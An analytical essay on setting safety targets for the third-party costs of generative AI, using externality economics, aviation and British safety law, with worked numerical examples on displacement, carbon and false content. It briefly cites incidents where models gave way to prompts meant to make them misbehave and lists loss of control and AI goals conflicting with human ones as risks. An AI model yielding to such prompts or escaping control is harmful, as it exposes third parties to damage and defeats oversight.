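# Safety targets for the social costs of widely used generative AI

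## What an externality is and what a safety target contains

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. More than a billion people use it. Each use mainly concerns the company that offers the product (the provider) and the person using it, and either can walk away from terms they dislike. But some of the costs fall on people who neither sell nor use it. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot might read about a court case that a chatbot invented and lose half an hour finding out that it never happened. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that an activity puts on outsiders and that its price does not include. A safety target is a stated limit on such a harm, together with a way to tell whether anyone has kept to it. The reasons for setting safety targets come from economics, and their form comes largely from aviation.

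### Costs that the price leaves out

Arthur Pigou described the idea in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He considered a person A who provides a paid service to a person B and, in doing so, harms others who cannot make A compensate them. One of his examples was factory smoke, which in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and made households spend more on washing, cleaning and lighting. Others were game preserves whose rabbits overrun a neighbour's land, cars that wear out the road, and the sale of alcohol, which he thought should carry the cost of the extra policemen and prisons it made necessary.

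Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Pigou did not use the word "externality". He wrote of a gap between private and social net product, meaning the difference between what the last unit of investment yields to the investor and what it yields to society as a whole. When the investor's yield is higher than society's, self-interested investors expand the activity too far. This is a claim about the last unit, not about whether the activity as a whole is worth having.

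Let Q be the quantity of use of some AI product, and let the marginal benefit, the value to users of one more unit, be 100 − Q. The first unit is then worth almost 100 and the eightieth about 20. Each unit costs the provider 20 to supply, competition holds the price at 20, and each unit also puts a cost of 20 on outsiders. Users go on until one more unit is worth just what they pay for it:

100 − Q = 20, so Q = 80.

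A calculation that includes the outsiders sets the marginal benefit equal to both costs:

100 − Q = 20 + 20, so Q = 60.

The waste comes from the units between 60 and 80. Each costs 40 in total, but the value to the user falls from 40 at unit 60 to 20 at unit 80. The shortfall therefore grows from 0 to 20 over these 20 units, and the total waste is the area of a triangle, ½ × 20 × 20 = 200.

At the best quantity of 60 units, outsiders still bear 60 × 20 = 1,200 of harm, only a quarter less than the 1,600 they would bear at the market quantity of 80. This residual harm remains because the first 60 units are worth more to their users than they cost society as a whole. Counting all benefits and costs, society gains 1,800 at 60 units, 1,600 at 80, and nothing under a ban. Ending use to reach zero harm would therefore give up the 1,600 of net benefit at the market quantity to eliminate a waste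 of 200.

The sum doesn't show who gains. The 1,200 is a real loss to people who may have got nothing in return, and whether they deserve compensation is a question of fairness that totals can't settle. The sum also treats the harm per unit as fixed. If the provider can cut the harm from 20 to 5 by spending 5 more per unit, the full cost per unit drops to 30, the best quantity rises to 70, and the total harm falls to 350. This is a good reason to set a target for the harm, where possible, and leave the amount of use alone.

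Now suppose the cost to outsiders is 80 per unit. The full cost is then 100 per unit, and since no unit is worth that much, the best quantity is zero. The market still settles at 80 units because the price has not changed. Users gain 3,200 and outsiders lose 6,400, so a ban would be the right policy. On this reasoning, whether a harm calls for a ban or a limit depends on how the harm per unit compares with the value of the most valuable uses.

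### Why the parties do not settle it themselves

Economists who followed Pigou usually proposed taxing the person who does the harm, or making him pay damages. Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this framing overlooks the reciprocal nature of harm, since protecting one party harms the other. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door, and stopping the machinery would spare the doctor only by hurting the confectioner. We therefore need to find out which harm is more serious.

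He then argued that, if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would find this out for themselves. A cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crop a year, and three destroy 6. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, and he forgoes that money if he keeps it. The steer costs him the same either way, so the herd ends up the same size, and the law affects only which of the two is richer.

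Sometimes the victim of a harm should be the one to adapt. Coase imagined a farmer whose field would earn $2 a year after expenses if a neighbour's cattle did not do $3 of damage to the crop. If the cattle-raiser were liable for the damage, he would pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted, and both would be better off. AI probably has similar cases. For example, it may well be cheaper for a school to change how it examines its pupils than for a provider to stop its product from writing essays.

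The same bargain is possible in theory in the example with 80 units. If use fell to 60, outsiders would save 400 and users would lose 200, so any payment between those sums would leave both groups better off. But if the figures are in millions of dollars a year and the outsiders number 100 million, each would save only $4 a year. The total gain from the deal is $200 million, or $2 per outsider, and it disappears if finding, informing and signing up each person costs more than that. Each person is also tempted not to contribute, since those who pay nothing enjoy the improvement just as much as those who pay.

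Coase himself called the assumption that deals cost nothing very unrealistic, because the parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought government regulation was particularly likely to do better than the market where smoke affects a vast number of people. But he also stressed that regulation has its own costs, since officials are fallible and subject to political pressure, and a general rule will apply to some cases it does not fit. He thought doing nothing was often the least costly course.

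People who bear the social costs of generative AI are much more like the townspeople under the smoke than the farmer. There are many of them, each loses little, and they often cannot tell whose product did the damage. The case for some public limit is therefore fairly strong. But a limit is not automatically justified, and anyone who proposes a target should explain what measuring and enforcing it will cost.

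### Losses that pass through prices

Only some losses to third parties belong in the calculation. Since the early 1930s, following Jacob Viner, economists have distinguished technological externalities from pecuniary ones. A technological externality uses up or damages something real, such as clean air or an hour of someone's time, while a pecuniary externality is a loss that reaches others only through changed prices or wages.

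Pigou had already explained why the difference matters. When a new method of production lowers prices, buyers gain whatever the old producers lose through the lower price. Take a translator who charges $100 for a document until an AI product brings the price down to $40. If she carries on at the new price, she loses $60 and her client gains $60. If she switches to other work, where the same time is worth $50, she loses $50 and the client still gains $60. No real resources are wasted in either case. Pigou was answering writers who held that a new method should bear the cost of the old plant it makes worthless, which he called a "somewhat specious fallacy". On their view, railways should have compensated the canals, and towns that owned gasworks were right to obstruct electric light. The British Board of Trade followed the same reasoning as Pigou in 1910, when it approved electric lighting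 at Ardrossan without the consent of the town's corporation.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it considers only total gains and losses, and the client's savings don't replace the translator's lost income. It also assumes she can find other work. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing labour with AI is not in itself an externality, but argue that doing so on a large scale may reduce the value of the same skills in many occupations at once, so that workers can't recover by changing jobs. Payroll tax revenue may also fall just as more people need public support. Taxpayers who never bought or sold a translation would then bear some of the costs.

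Electricity is harder to classify. Faivre and Cen regard rising bills near data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, as strong evidence of an externality, but they conflate two kinds of loss that may look identical on a bill. If a bill rises because data centres bid for the same power, the loss is pecuniary, and the seller of the power gains what the household loses. They also describe a second case, in which a utility builds capacity for demand that never arrives and then recovers the money from all its customers. Real resources have then gone into idle equipment, and the neighbours are paying for somebody else's mistaken forecast.

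### The parts of a safety target

Once a harm is included in the calculation, the limit on it needs a form that people can check. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, provides a well-developed model in its *Safety Management Manual* (2018), written for governments and aviation companies. The manual distinguishes objectives, indicators and targets, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "safety goals". An objective is a broad statement of what an organisation wants, such as fewer runway accidents. An indicator is the quantity used to measure progress towards that objective. A target is the value the indicator should reach within a given period.

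ICAO gives the example of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway. An organisation records 100 of them per million movements (take-offs and landings) in 2018 and sets out to halve the rate by 2022, with yearly milestones of fewer than 78 in 2019, fewer than 64 in 2020 and fewer than 55 in 2021. The steps shrink because early gains are easier. The manual describes this path as a cut of roughly 12 per cent a year, which is correct only as an average share of the 2018 figure. Cutting 12 per cent from each year's new level would bring the rate to 60 in 2022, not 50, so anyone who sets a percentage target needs to state what it is a percentage of.

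A complete target for the social costs of AI has six parts. The table shows the runway case alongside a target for the invented AI product above.

| Part | Runway excursions | The AI product in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Excursions per million movements in a year | Cost to outsiders in a year |
| Baseline | 100, the figure for 2018 | 1,600, the harm at 80 units of use |
| Limit | 50, with milestones of 78, 64 and 55 | 1,200 |
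| Date | 2022 | Say, 2030 |
| Responsible party | Named staff who collect, check, report and act on the figure | The provider |
| Consequence | A review when the figure passes a trigger | A penalty or a required change to the product |

The provider in the right-hand column could meet the limit with 60 units of use, or with 80 units and a harm of 15 on each. The baseline is also a choice. ICAO uses the level when measurement begins, which suits an industry that wants to improve on its own record. Measuring what AI has added to a harm requires an estimate of what the level would have been without AI. False stories circulated long before chatbots did, and a baseline of zero would count all of them against providers.

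Aviation offers least help on consequences. ICAO defines a trigger as a value of the indicator that sets off an evaluation or a remedy. One way to set it is to take the average of past years and add one or two standard deviations, a measure of how much the figures usually scatter. If the average was 80 and the standard deviation 10, the triggers would be 90 and 100. A more erratic history therefore leads to a more lenient trigger, which is a drawback if the erratic history is itself the problem. ICAO adds that triggers suit purely technical systems, such as engines, better than systems that involve many people. Once a trigger is reached, managers may choose whether to act.

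Such a mild arrangement may be enough for an airline, because a careless airline loses aircraft and passengers. But a provider whose product harms outsiders loses little or nothing from that harm, which is what makes it an externality, so the provider's target needs a consequence imposed from outside.

Targets can also do damage. ICAO gives the example of safety reports, which staff file when something goes wrong. If managers set a maximum number of reports, people stop reporting, and if they set a minimum, people report trivial problems. ICAO concludes that some indicators are better left without a target and used only to watch the trend.

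Aviation has recently moved further in that direction. Its earlier rules required each state to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its whole aviation system. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) replaces that requirement from 26 November 2026. States must then set indicators, with qualitative evidence where they need it, and targets "where appropriate". Aviation counts its accidents far better than anyone counts the social costs of AI, yet states still found it difficult to set a single acceptable level. This suggests getting the indicator to work before arguing about the limit, though it does not show that targets for AI are hopeless.

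### What wide use adds

The aviation model's preference for rates over plain counts is wrong for this subject. ICAO prefers rates because a count misleads when traffic changes. Its manual gives the example of three altitude busts (flights that stray from their assigned height) in one month and six in the next, when traffic has doubled. The manual says the rate falls, though with exactly twice the traffic it would stay the same. Rates are right for passengers, who care about the risk of the flight they are on, but outsiders bear the total harm. Suppose the provider in the example halves the harm per unit from 20 to 10, while the product becomes so popular that the marginal benefit rises to 200 − Q. Use climbs from 80 to 180, and total harm rises from 1,600 to 1,800. Outsiders are then worse off, even though the provider can truthfully report that its product is twice as safe.

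A target of this kind also differs from the capability thresholds in AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle their most powerful models, because it adds up the effects of ordinary use. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. It applies to one model at a time and is meant to address a rare catastrophe, whose probability Faivre and Cen call inherently speculative. A model may stay below every such threshold and still cause considerable harm through ordinary use. If a billion people each get five answers a day, and one answer in 10,000 makes someone other than the user lose ten minutes, the total loss is about 83,000 hours a day.

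Wide use also changes who the users are. A few technologies, such as the worst pathogens, are too dangerous for anyone to handle safely. An airliner is safe with trained professionals, and a car is safe with almost anyone who is neither reckless nor malicious. Nobody could do serious harm with other things, such as the items passengers may carry onto a plane. Where a technology falls on this range depends partly on the laws and habits around it, and society responds accordingly with bans, professional restrictions, licences or nothing at all. Aviation can rely on training, and one of ICAO's indicators is the percentage of pilots trained for a certain kind of approach, but an AI provider cannot train a billion people. It offers its product to everyone without requiring a licence, as if nobody could do harm with it, although the product is probably more like a car at best.

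The difference between careful use and actual use can outweigh everything else in the measurement. Suppose that of a million uses, 900,000 are careful, 99,000 careless and 1,000 malicious, and that one in 100,000 careful uses harms an outsider, as do one in 1,000 careless uses and half of malicious uses. Careful use then causes 9 harms, careless use 99 and malicious use 500, for a total of 608. A provider that tested its product only on careful users would expect 10 harms per million uses. The indicator for a product that is open to everyone has to draw on the uses that actually occur, including those the provider's terms forbid.

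## Deciding which harms the target should cover

Almost any complaint about AI is a candidate for a safety target, but nobody could measure or enforce a target that covered them all. The target should cover a harm only if it falls on third parties, generative AI adds a measurable amount to it, and no existing rule already charges for it.

The third-party test applies to each use of a product, not to each person. A woman who talks to a chatbot every day is still a third party when a stranger makes a fake video of her. But a man who comes to depend on a chatbot for company is harmed by his own use, so his case belongs to consumer protection, even if the harm is serious and he didn't understand the risk. The test of added harm depends on a baseline. Where nobody can yet estimate one, it is better to track the trend than to set a limit, as ICAO does with some of its indicators.

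### Who the recorded incidents harmed

Incident records give some idea of how many harms pass the first test. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault, taken from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. People submit reports to both, and reviewers check them. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and resolved every disagreement through discussion. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups that were harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and all the contributing factors.

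Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. The most common category was harm to people's autonomy, largely through impersonation, and all but one of these cases harmed someone other than the user. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or about 40 per cent. Hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, contributed to 56 and was the most frequent source of harm to people who did use the system. Going by these reports, making models more accurate would therefore mainly protect users.

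An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues, covering 639 incidents with all kinds of AI, found nearly the opposite. The vast majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system, and most involved no malice. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI itself. They may be right, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, so some of the difference could come from the method.

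The counts also have biases that matter for safety targets. Both collections define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly hardly appear. AI's demand for resources is listed as a cause in only three of the 499 incidents. Deepfakes are probably over-reported because they make news. When a report was unclear about what had happened, the coders assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake. The study is good evidence that reported incidents often harm third parties, but it doesn't show whether deepfakes do more damage than lost work or power shortages.

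### Whether these harms belong to AI safety

Some researchers would object to calling a limit on such harms a "safety" target. The label matters because it attracts funding, researchers and invitations to advise governments. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that used the word differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety problems. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

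In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad use of the term, counting research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They argue that the line between everyday and catastrophic harm is arbitrary, because the two often have the same causes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of the text it learned from. Some imagined catastrophes, such as the permanent loss of democratic control, are larger versions of problems that researchers already study. They also worry that a field confined to future catastrophes would let companies talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

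Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) go further in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, suggesting that the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of human agency and economic dignity at work. To answer those who care only about catastrophe, they borrow the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive catastrophes, such as an AI takeover, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until they fail. Lost work could contribute to the second kind, but they don't estimate how much displacement it would take. And although they call for prioritizing work in their title, they ask only for additional attention to it in their reply to critics.

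The case for a narrow definition is that the stakes are large and too few people are available to work on them. Suppose a disaster that would kill a billion people has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, although in nearly every year nothing happens. Victims of ordinary harms create pressure for a remedy when they complain, sue and vote, but a disaster of that size has no victims beforehand and may leave no chance to learn afterwards. If "safety" covers both, a company can staff its safety team to work on whatever causes the most complaints that month and neglect the disaster.

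Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broad definition only stops work on catastrophe from taking priority automatically. If such work prevents more harm than the alternatives, it will still come first. This is correct in principle, but I doubt it answers the practical worry that work on everyday harms will dilute work on catastrophe. Anyone comparing the two will have counts of everyday harms but only guesses about catastrophic ones, and a safety target makes this imbalance worse by penalizing the harms that can be counted. As a precaution, targets for everyday harms should have their own staff and budget, and capability thresholds should be left to the companies' frontier frameworks. The fear of dilution would then not justify leaving third parties unprotected.

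### Job displacement

Job displacement may be hard to exclude from the target. In the earlier example, the client's gain matched the translator's loss, but economists have described two situations in which firms would still automate too much.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose seven identical firms each pay workers $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. Automating one task saves a firm $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of her lost wage through a new job or benefits, so she is $70 worse off. She would have spent half of that on the seven firms' products, so their combined revenue falls by $35. The firm that automated the task loses only a seventh of this, or $5, and its rivals lose the other $30.

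Some tasks are harder to hand over than others. Let the cost of fitting AI to a task rise evenly from zero for the easiest to $100 for the hardest. Each firm then automates until this cost equals its own gain:

70 − 5 = 65, so it automates 65 per cent of its tasks.

If the firms could bind themselves to act together, they would count the whole loss of revenue:

70 − 35 = 35, so they would automate 35 per cent.

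Averaged over all tasks, automation adds about $6.10 of profit per task at 35 per cent automation but only $1.60 at 65 per cent, while workers' losses rise from $24.50 to $45.50 per task. Owners and workers would both prefer 35 per cent, but each firm does better by automating 65 per cent whatever the others do, so firms would not keep a promise to automate less.

The result depends on competition and on how much income displaced workers recover. A single firm would bear the whole $35 and stop automating at 35 per cent, while a very large number of firms would go to almost 70 per cent. If displaced workers recovered all their income, the problem would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think incomplete recovery is much more likely, since workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses. But they say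 too few workers have been displaced so far for the effect to show. The sign of it would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs.

It is also difficult to call this a market failure because, in the basic model, firms always produce the same amount, so weaker spending only lowers the price. Buyers as a group then get the same goods for less money, a saving the calculation leaves out. On a strict reading, the $35 is still a pecuniary loss. It becomes real waste if prices are slow to fall, because goods then go unsold and people and machines stand idle.

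*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) makes an argument to which this objection doesn't apply. Losses through prices and wages cancel out in the usual calculation only if people can insure themselves and borrow. Displaced workers often can't. Their income falls at once and recovers slowly as they retrain or search for work, and few lenders will lend against a job the borrower hasn't found yet. A firm that can raise money at 5 per cent will give up $100 this year for $106 next year, while a displaced worker who is behind on the rent might prefer $100 now to $120 next year. Firms use their own rate to decide how fast to automate, so they automate too fast even for a government that cares about efficiency but not equality.

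In a version of their model fitted to the American economy, Beraja and Zorzi found that half of the shift to automation would take 15 years without intervention and 22 years under the best policy. That policy was a tax on automation that started at about 5 per cent, rose to 7 per cent over a decade and fell to roughly zero by year 25. It raised the welfare of workers in automated occupations by the equivalent of 0.80 per cent more consumption. Other workers lost 0.19 per cent and new generations 0.08 per cent, and the overall gain was 0.20 per cent. The model matches occupational wages since 1980, so these figures describe an earlier wave of automation and are little guide to how fast generative AI should spread.

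Hazra and colleagues set out the opposing view that markets adapt. The Industrial Revolution put artisans out of work and then created new industries, and heavy restrictions might have prevented the new jobs as well as saving the old ones. Both models are compatible with this view, because the failure in each depends on what happens to displaced workers while markets adapt. The models therefore support including the income that displaced workers fail to recover and the time recovery takes, but they don't justify a limit on the number of jobs that AI replaces.

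### Carbon that already has a price

Carbon emissions clearly harm third parties, and a data centre's electricity use gives at least a starting point for estimating AI's contribution. But a target might charge for these emissions twice if existing taxes already cover them. Faivre and Cen raise this objection to taxing AI's environmental costs and conclude that a tax should cover only damage that existing taxes miss.

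Charging twice can be as wasteful as not charging at all. In the earlier example, each unit of use cost 20 to supply and imposed 20 on outsiders, and the best quantity was 60. Suppose a carbon tax of 20 already covers the outside cost. If a regulator who overlooks this adds another charge of 20, users will stop where

100 − Q = 20 + 20 + 20, so Q = 40.

The units between 40 and 60 were worth more than their full cost of 40, and society now loses them. The loss is ½ × 20 × 20 = 200, the same as the waste when there was no charge.

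An existing price often covers only part of the damage, however. If a tonne of carbon does $100 of harm and the local tax is $40, the remaining $60 still belongs in the calculation. But if an emissions cap sets a fixed number of permits for all power stations, a data centre that uses more electricity pushes up the price of permits, and somebody else has to emit less. Total emissions under the cap stay the same whether the data centre uses more electricity or less, so a separate carbon limit for AI would achieve little unless the government also cancelled the permits it freed.

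Whether the target should cover emissions from electricity therefore depends on where the electricity comes from, and a provider with data centres in several countries may need to count these emissions in some countries and not in others. A carbon price also does not cover the water a data centre uses, or the emissions from making its chips in a country that has no carbon price.

### False content and the person who asked for it

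False content raises the question of who caused the harm. Li and colleagues found several cases in which someone submitted AI-generated falsehoods to a court. They recorded that the model had invented the material and the person had not checked it, and the harm required both failures. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce said she hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make things up. She could have looked the cases up, but the provider could have made such inventions rarer for every lawyer.

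Deliberate fakes are a harder case, but a safety target concerns the rate of harm across all uses, so a user's bad conduct does not exempt the provider. This holds even though a man who makes a fake pornographic image of a classmate may well be the guilty one, and the software no more to blame than a forger's pen. Pigou wanted the sale of alcohol to carry the cost of extra policemen, although it was the drinkers who broke the law. The victim of a fake often can't find out who made it, while a provider that runs its model on its own computers can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts.

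That reasoning is much weaker when the provider has lost control of the model. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make fake nude images, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and alter. The original developer can't monitor how people use their copies or take the copies back. It then makes more sense to hold responsible whoever runs the website that offers the tool.

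The researchers recorded 198 incidents of malicious use, but only 13 incidents in which a safeguard failed and 19 in which a model gave way to prompts designed to make it misbehave. The last two figures are probably too low, because press reports rarely describe how a fake was made. Even so, much malicious use seems to have happened without anyone bypassing a safeguard, either because the tool had no relevant one or because it was working as its makers intended.

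The test of added harm is also difficult to apply to misinformation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued that the bottleneck for misinformation is distribution, not creation. If so, ten times as many false articles need not lead to ten times as many false beliefs. But a single item can do damage. In 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a dip in the American stock market. It seems right for the target to include false content that a provider could have prevented at reasonable cost, and to measure the effects of that content rather than the number of items.

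### What existing lists include and omit

Anyone setting a target can start from existing lists of harms, but these serve different purposes. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A provider could therefore add damage to the public record or to the economy, but the provider makes the initial decision about whether to include them.

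The Code's short list reflects the AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models. But lost work and emissions can come from wide use of ordinary models.

The AI Risk Repository, a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is much broader. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). By March 2026, the database held 1,725 risks from 74 sources (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). The table compares some of the subdomains with the Code's four named risks, using percentages from the smaller collection.

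| Subdomain in the Repository | Among the Code's four named risks? | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | No | 3% | 37% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | No | 1% | 16% |
| Inequality and worse employment | No | 3% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | No | 4% | 38% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Partly, as manipulation | 6% | 51% |
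| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Yes | 5% | 57% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | Yes, as loss of control | 7% | 48% |

These percentages measure how often authors mention a risk, not how much harm it does. The average document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a target based on a single document would probably miss something important. Users also cannot simply filter the Repository for externalities, because Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release, but not by who suffers. Some entries, such as "governance failure", are conditions that allow harm rather than harms a provider could limit. The definition of environmental harm mentions energy, materials and carbon, but omits water and the electricity bills of people who live near data centres.

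Lists compiled from earlier lists can also miss new harms. When Li and colleagues coded their incidents, they had to add a harm they had not found in the literature, "overburdening ecosystems". Several magazines had closed their online submissions because their editors could not keep up with the number of poor AI-generated stories. This harm is modest, but it passes all three tests more easily than job losses or carbon emissions do, because the editors had not asked for the stories, a magazine can compare its submissions before and after chatbots arrived, and the senders don't compensate the magazines for the time they waste.

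## Deciding which harms to rule out and which to manage

Once a safety target covers a harm, someone has to decide how much of it to allow. A regulator can prohibit the harm regardless of any gain to the provider or its users. It can accept a tolerable level of the harm and make the provider reduce it to that level. Or it can allow the harm and make those who gain compensate those who lose. For generative AI, prohibition suits a short list of grave harms that a provider can prevent through its own conduct. Providers should reduce most harm from false or careless content to a tolerable level, and those who gain from generative AI should compensate people for most lost income.

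### The criteria and their conflicts

The more severe and harder to reverse a harm is, the stronger the case for prohibiting it. A girl whose classmates share a fake sexual image of her can't recall the copies, whereas a newspaper can correct a false date. The image also violates her rights, so nobody may do this to her even if others' total enjoyment exceeds her distress. The decision also depends on how much prevention costs and whether one provider can stop the harm alone.

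These criteria often conflict. Suppose twenty classmates see the fake image, while a million people each lose ten minutes to an invented news story. The story wastes about 167,000 hours, so anyone who only adds up losses will deal with it first, even though losing ten minutes violates nobody's rights. Severity can also conflict with control. Help with a cyberattack may do serious damage, yet one provider's refusal prevents little if the attacker can get the same help from a model on their own computer. The worst harms are often the rarest, which makes them expensive to find among billions of harmless answers.

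Combining all five criteria into a single score would hide these conflicts, so it is better to apply them in order. Severity, irreversibility and rights determine whether a harm is a candidate for prohibition. The provider's degree of control then determines exactly what the rule forbids it to do. Cost matters only for the remaining harms, some of which still deserve a ban because the damage outweighs even the most valuable uses. The drawback is that this order gives a lot of power to whoever defines the rights, since people who get a harm onto the prohibited list no longer have to show that preventing it is worth the cost.

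Compensation works when the loss is mainly financial and someone can identify who suffered it. It is wrong for the fake image, because a provider that pays $500 per victim has in effect bought permission. It also doesn't help the person who lost half an hour to the invented court case, because that person will never file a claim.

| Harm | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images of real people | Prohibit | They violate a right, and a provider can refuse to make them |
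| Invented facts in ordinary answers | Reduce | People can correct most of them, and a product with none would answer very little |
| Floods of AI-written stories sent to magazines | Reduce | Each story does little damage, and a provider can't judge every sender's purpose |
| Income that displaced workers don't recover | Compensate | The loss is in money, and preventing it would also cost clients their savings |
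| Bills for power plants built for data centres that never came | Compensate | The utility knows which customers paid |

### Tolerable risk in British safety law

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has spent decades deciding how much risk to allow. Its method began with nuclear power. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield's report on the Sizewell B power station inquiry recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did (HSE, 1988). In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to other hazards. This framework is still current, and HSE does not intend to change its principles, although it is reviewing its guidance for inspectors (HSE, 2025).

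HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits, unless someone can make the activity safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A broadly acceptable risk is about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life. Tolerable risks fall between the two. People put up with them for the sake of a benefit, on the understanding that someone has assessed the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable, and reviews it from time to time.

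HSE sets the upper boundary for the annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both. HSE offers these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, a British construction worker's annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000.

A limit on each person's risk, like a limit on a rate, doesn't cap the total harm. Among a billion people, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow 100,000 deaths a year. HSE recognises that many small risks can add up to something society won't accept, and it has a separate criterion for large accidents. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it expects one more often than once in 5,000 years.

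The key phrase, "as low as reasonably practicable", gets its legal meaning from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must therefore take a measure even if it costs somewhat more than it saves. HSE adds that the same standard applies whatever a company's ability to pay.

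HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example. A chemical plant will run for 25 years, and each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people. The expected number of deaths is

20 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 0.005.

HSE valued preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003, so avoiding these deaths is worth £6,684. Including the expected injuries brings the total to £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. The factor is lower for smaller risks. HSE records a rule of thumb of 2 for low risks to the public, 10 for high ones and up to 3 for risks to workers.

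Inspectors seldom do such calculations, because they can usually compare what a company does with established good practice. This is harder with generative AI, where few practices are established and the common ones may be bad. HSE warns that what a whole industry does isn't necessarily good practice.

Outright bans are rare under this system. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that evaporates easily and is therefore very hard to contain. HSE will also consider a ban when experts think the controls are adequate but the public, through democratic processes, remains unconvinced. Public concern can lead to stricter rules short of a ban. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies offering adventure activities, although few people had died in such activities before.

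### Vision Zero

Sweden's road safety policy, which Parliament adopted in 1997, rejects the idea of an acceptable number of deaths. Its long-term goal is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. *This is Vision Zero*, from the Swedish Transport Administration, compares roads with workplaces, railways, shipping and aviation, where people take it for granted that accidents should not kill anyone. Tingvall, in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*, calculates that roads would have to be 100 to 1,000 times safer to match the levels of risk accepted in other settings. He wants safety to be a condition that the road system must meet, not one item in a comparison of costs and benefits.

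Suppose a crash barrier would cost fifty times the value of the injuries it would prevent. Under HSE's test, the owner could leave it out and treat the decision as settled until the next review. A Swedish road authority might be unable to afford the barrier this year, but under Vision Zero any later death there would still count as a failure of the system.

Money is limited, however, and spending the price of that barrier on a dangerous junction might save more lives. Vision Zero gives little help with this choice, and people still die on Swedish roads. But it does prevent people from treating the remaining deaths as permitted, a habit that tolerability encourages. Tingvall also observes that road users are mostly passive victims of whatever safety measures others have chosen. This is even more true of third parties harmed by AI, since a driver at least chooses to make the journey.

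Vision Zero aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the road, not all accidents, so it does not support a demand that AI never give false answers. Trafikverket's *Vision Zero* explains that the policy also moves ultimate responsibility from road users to those who design the system, because people will always make mistakes. AI providers should similarly expect that some lawyers won't check their citations. The comparison is weaker for deliberate fakes, since road designers plan mainly for drivers who don't want to crash.

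### What a filter can do at a billion answers a day

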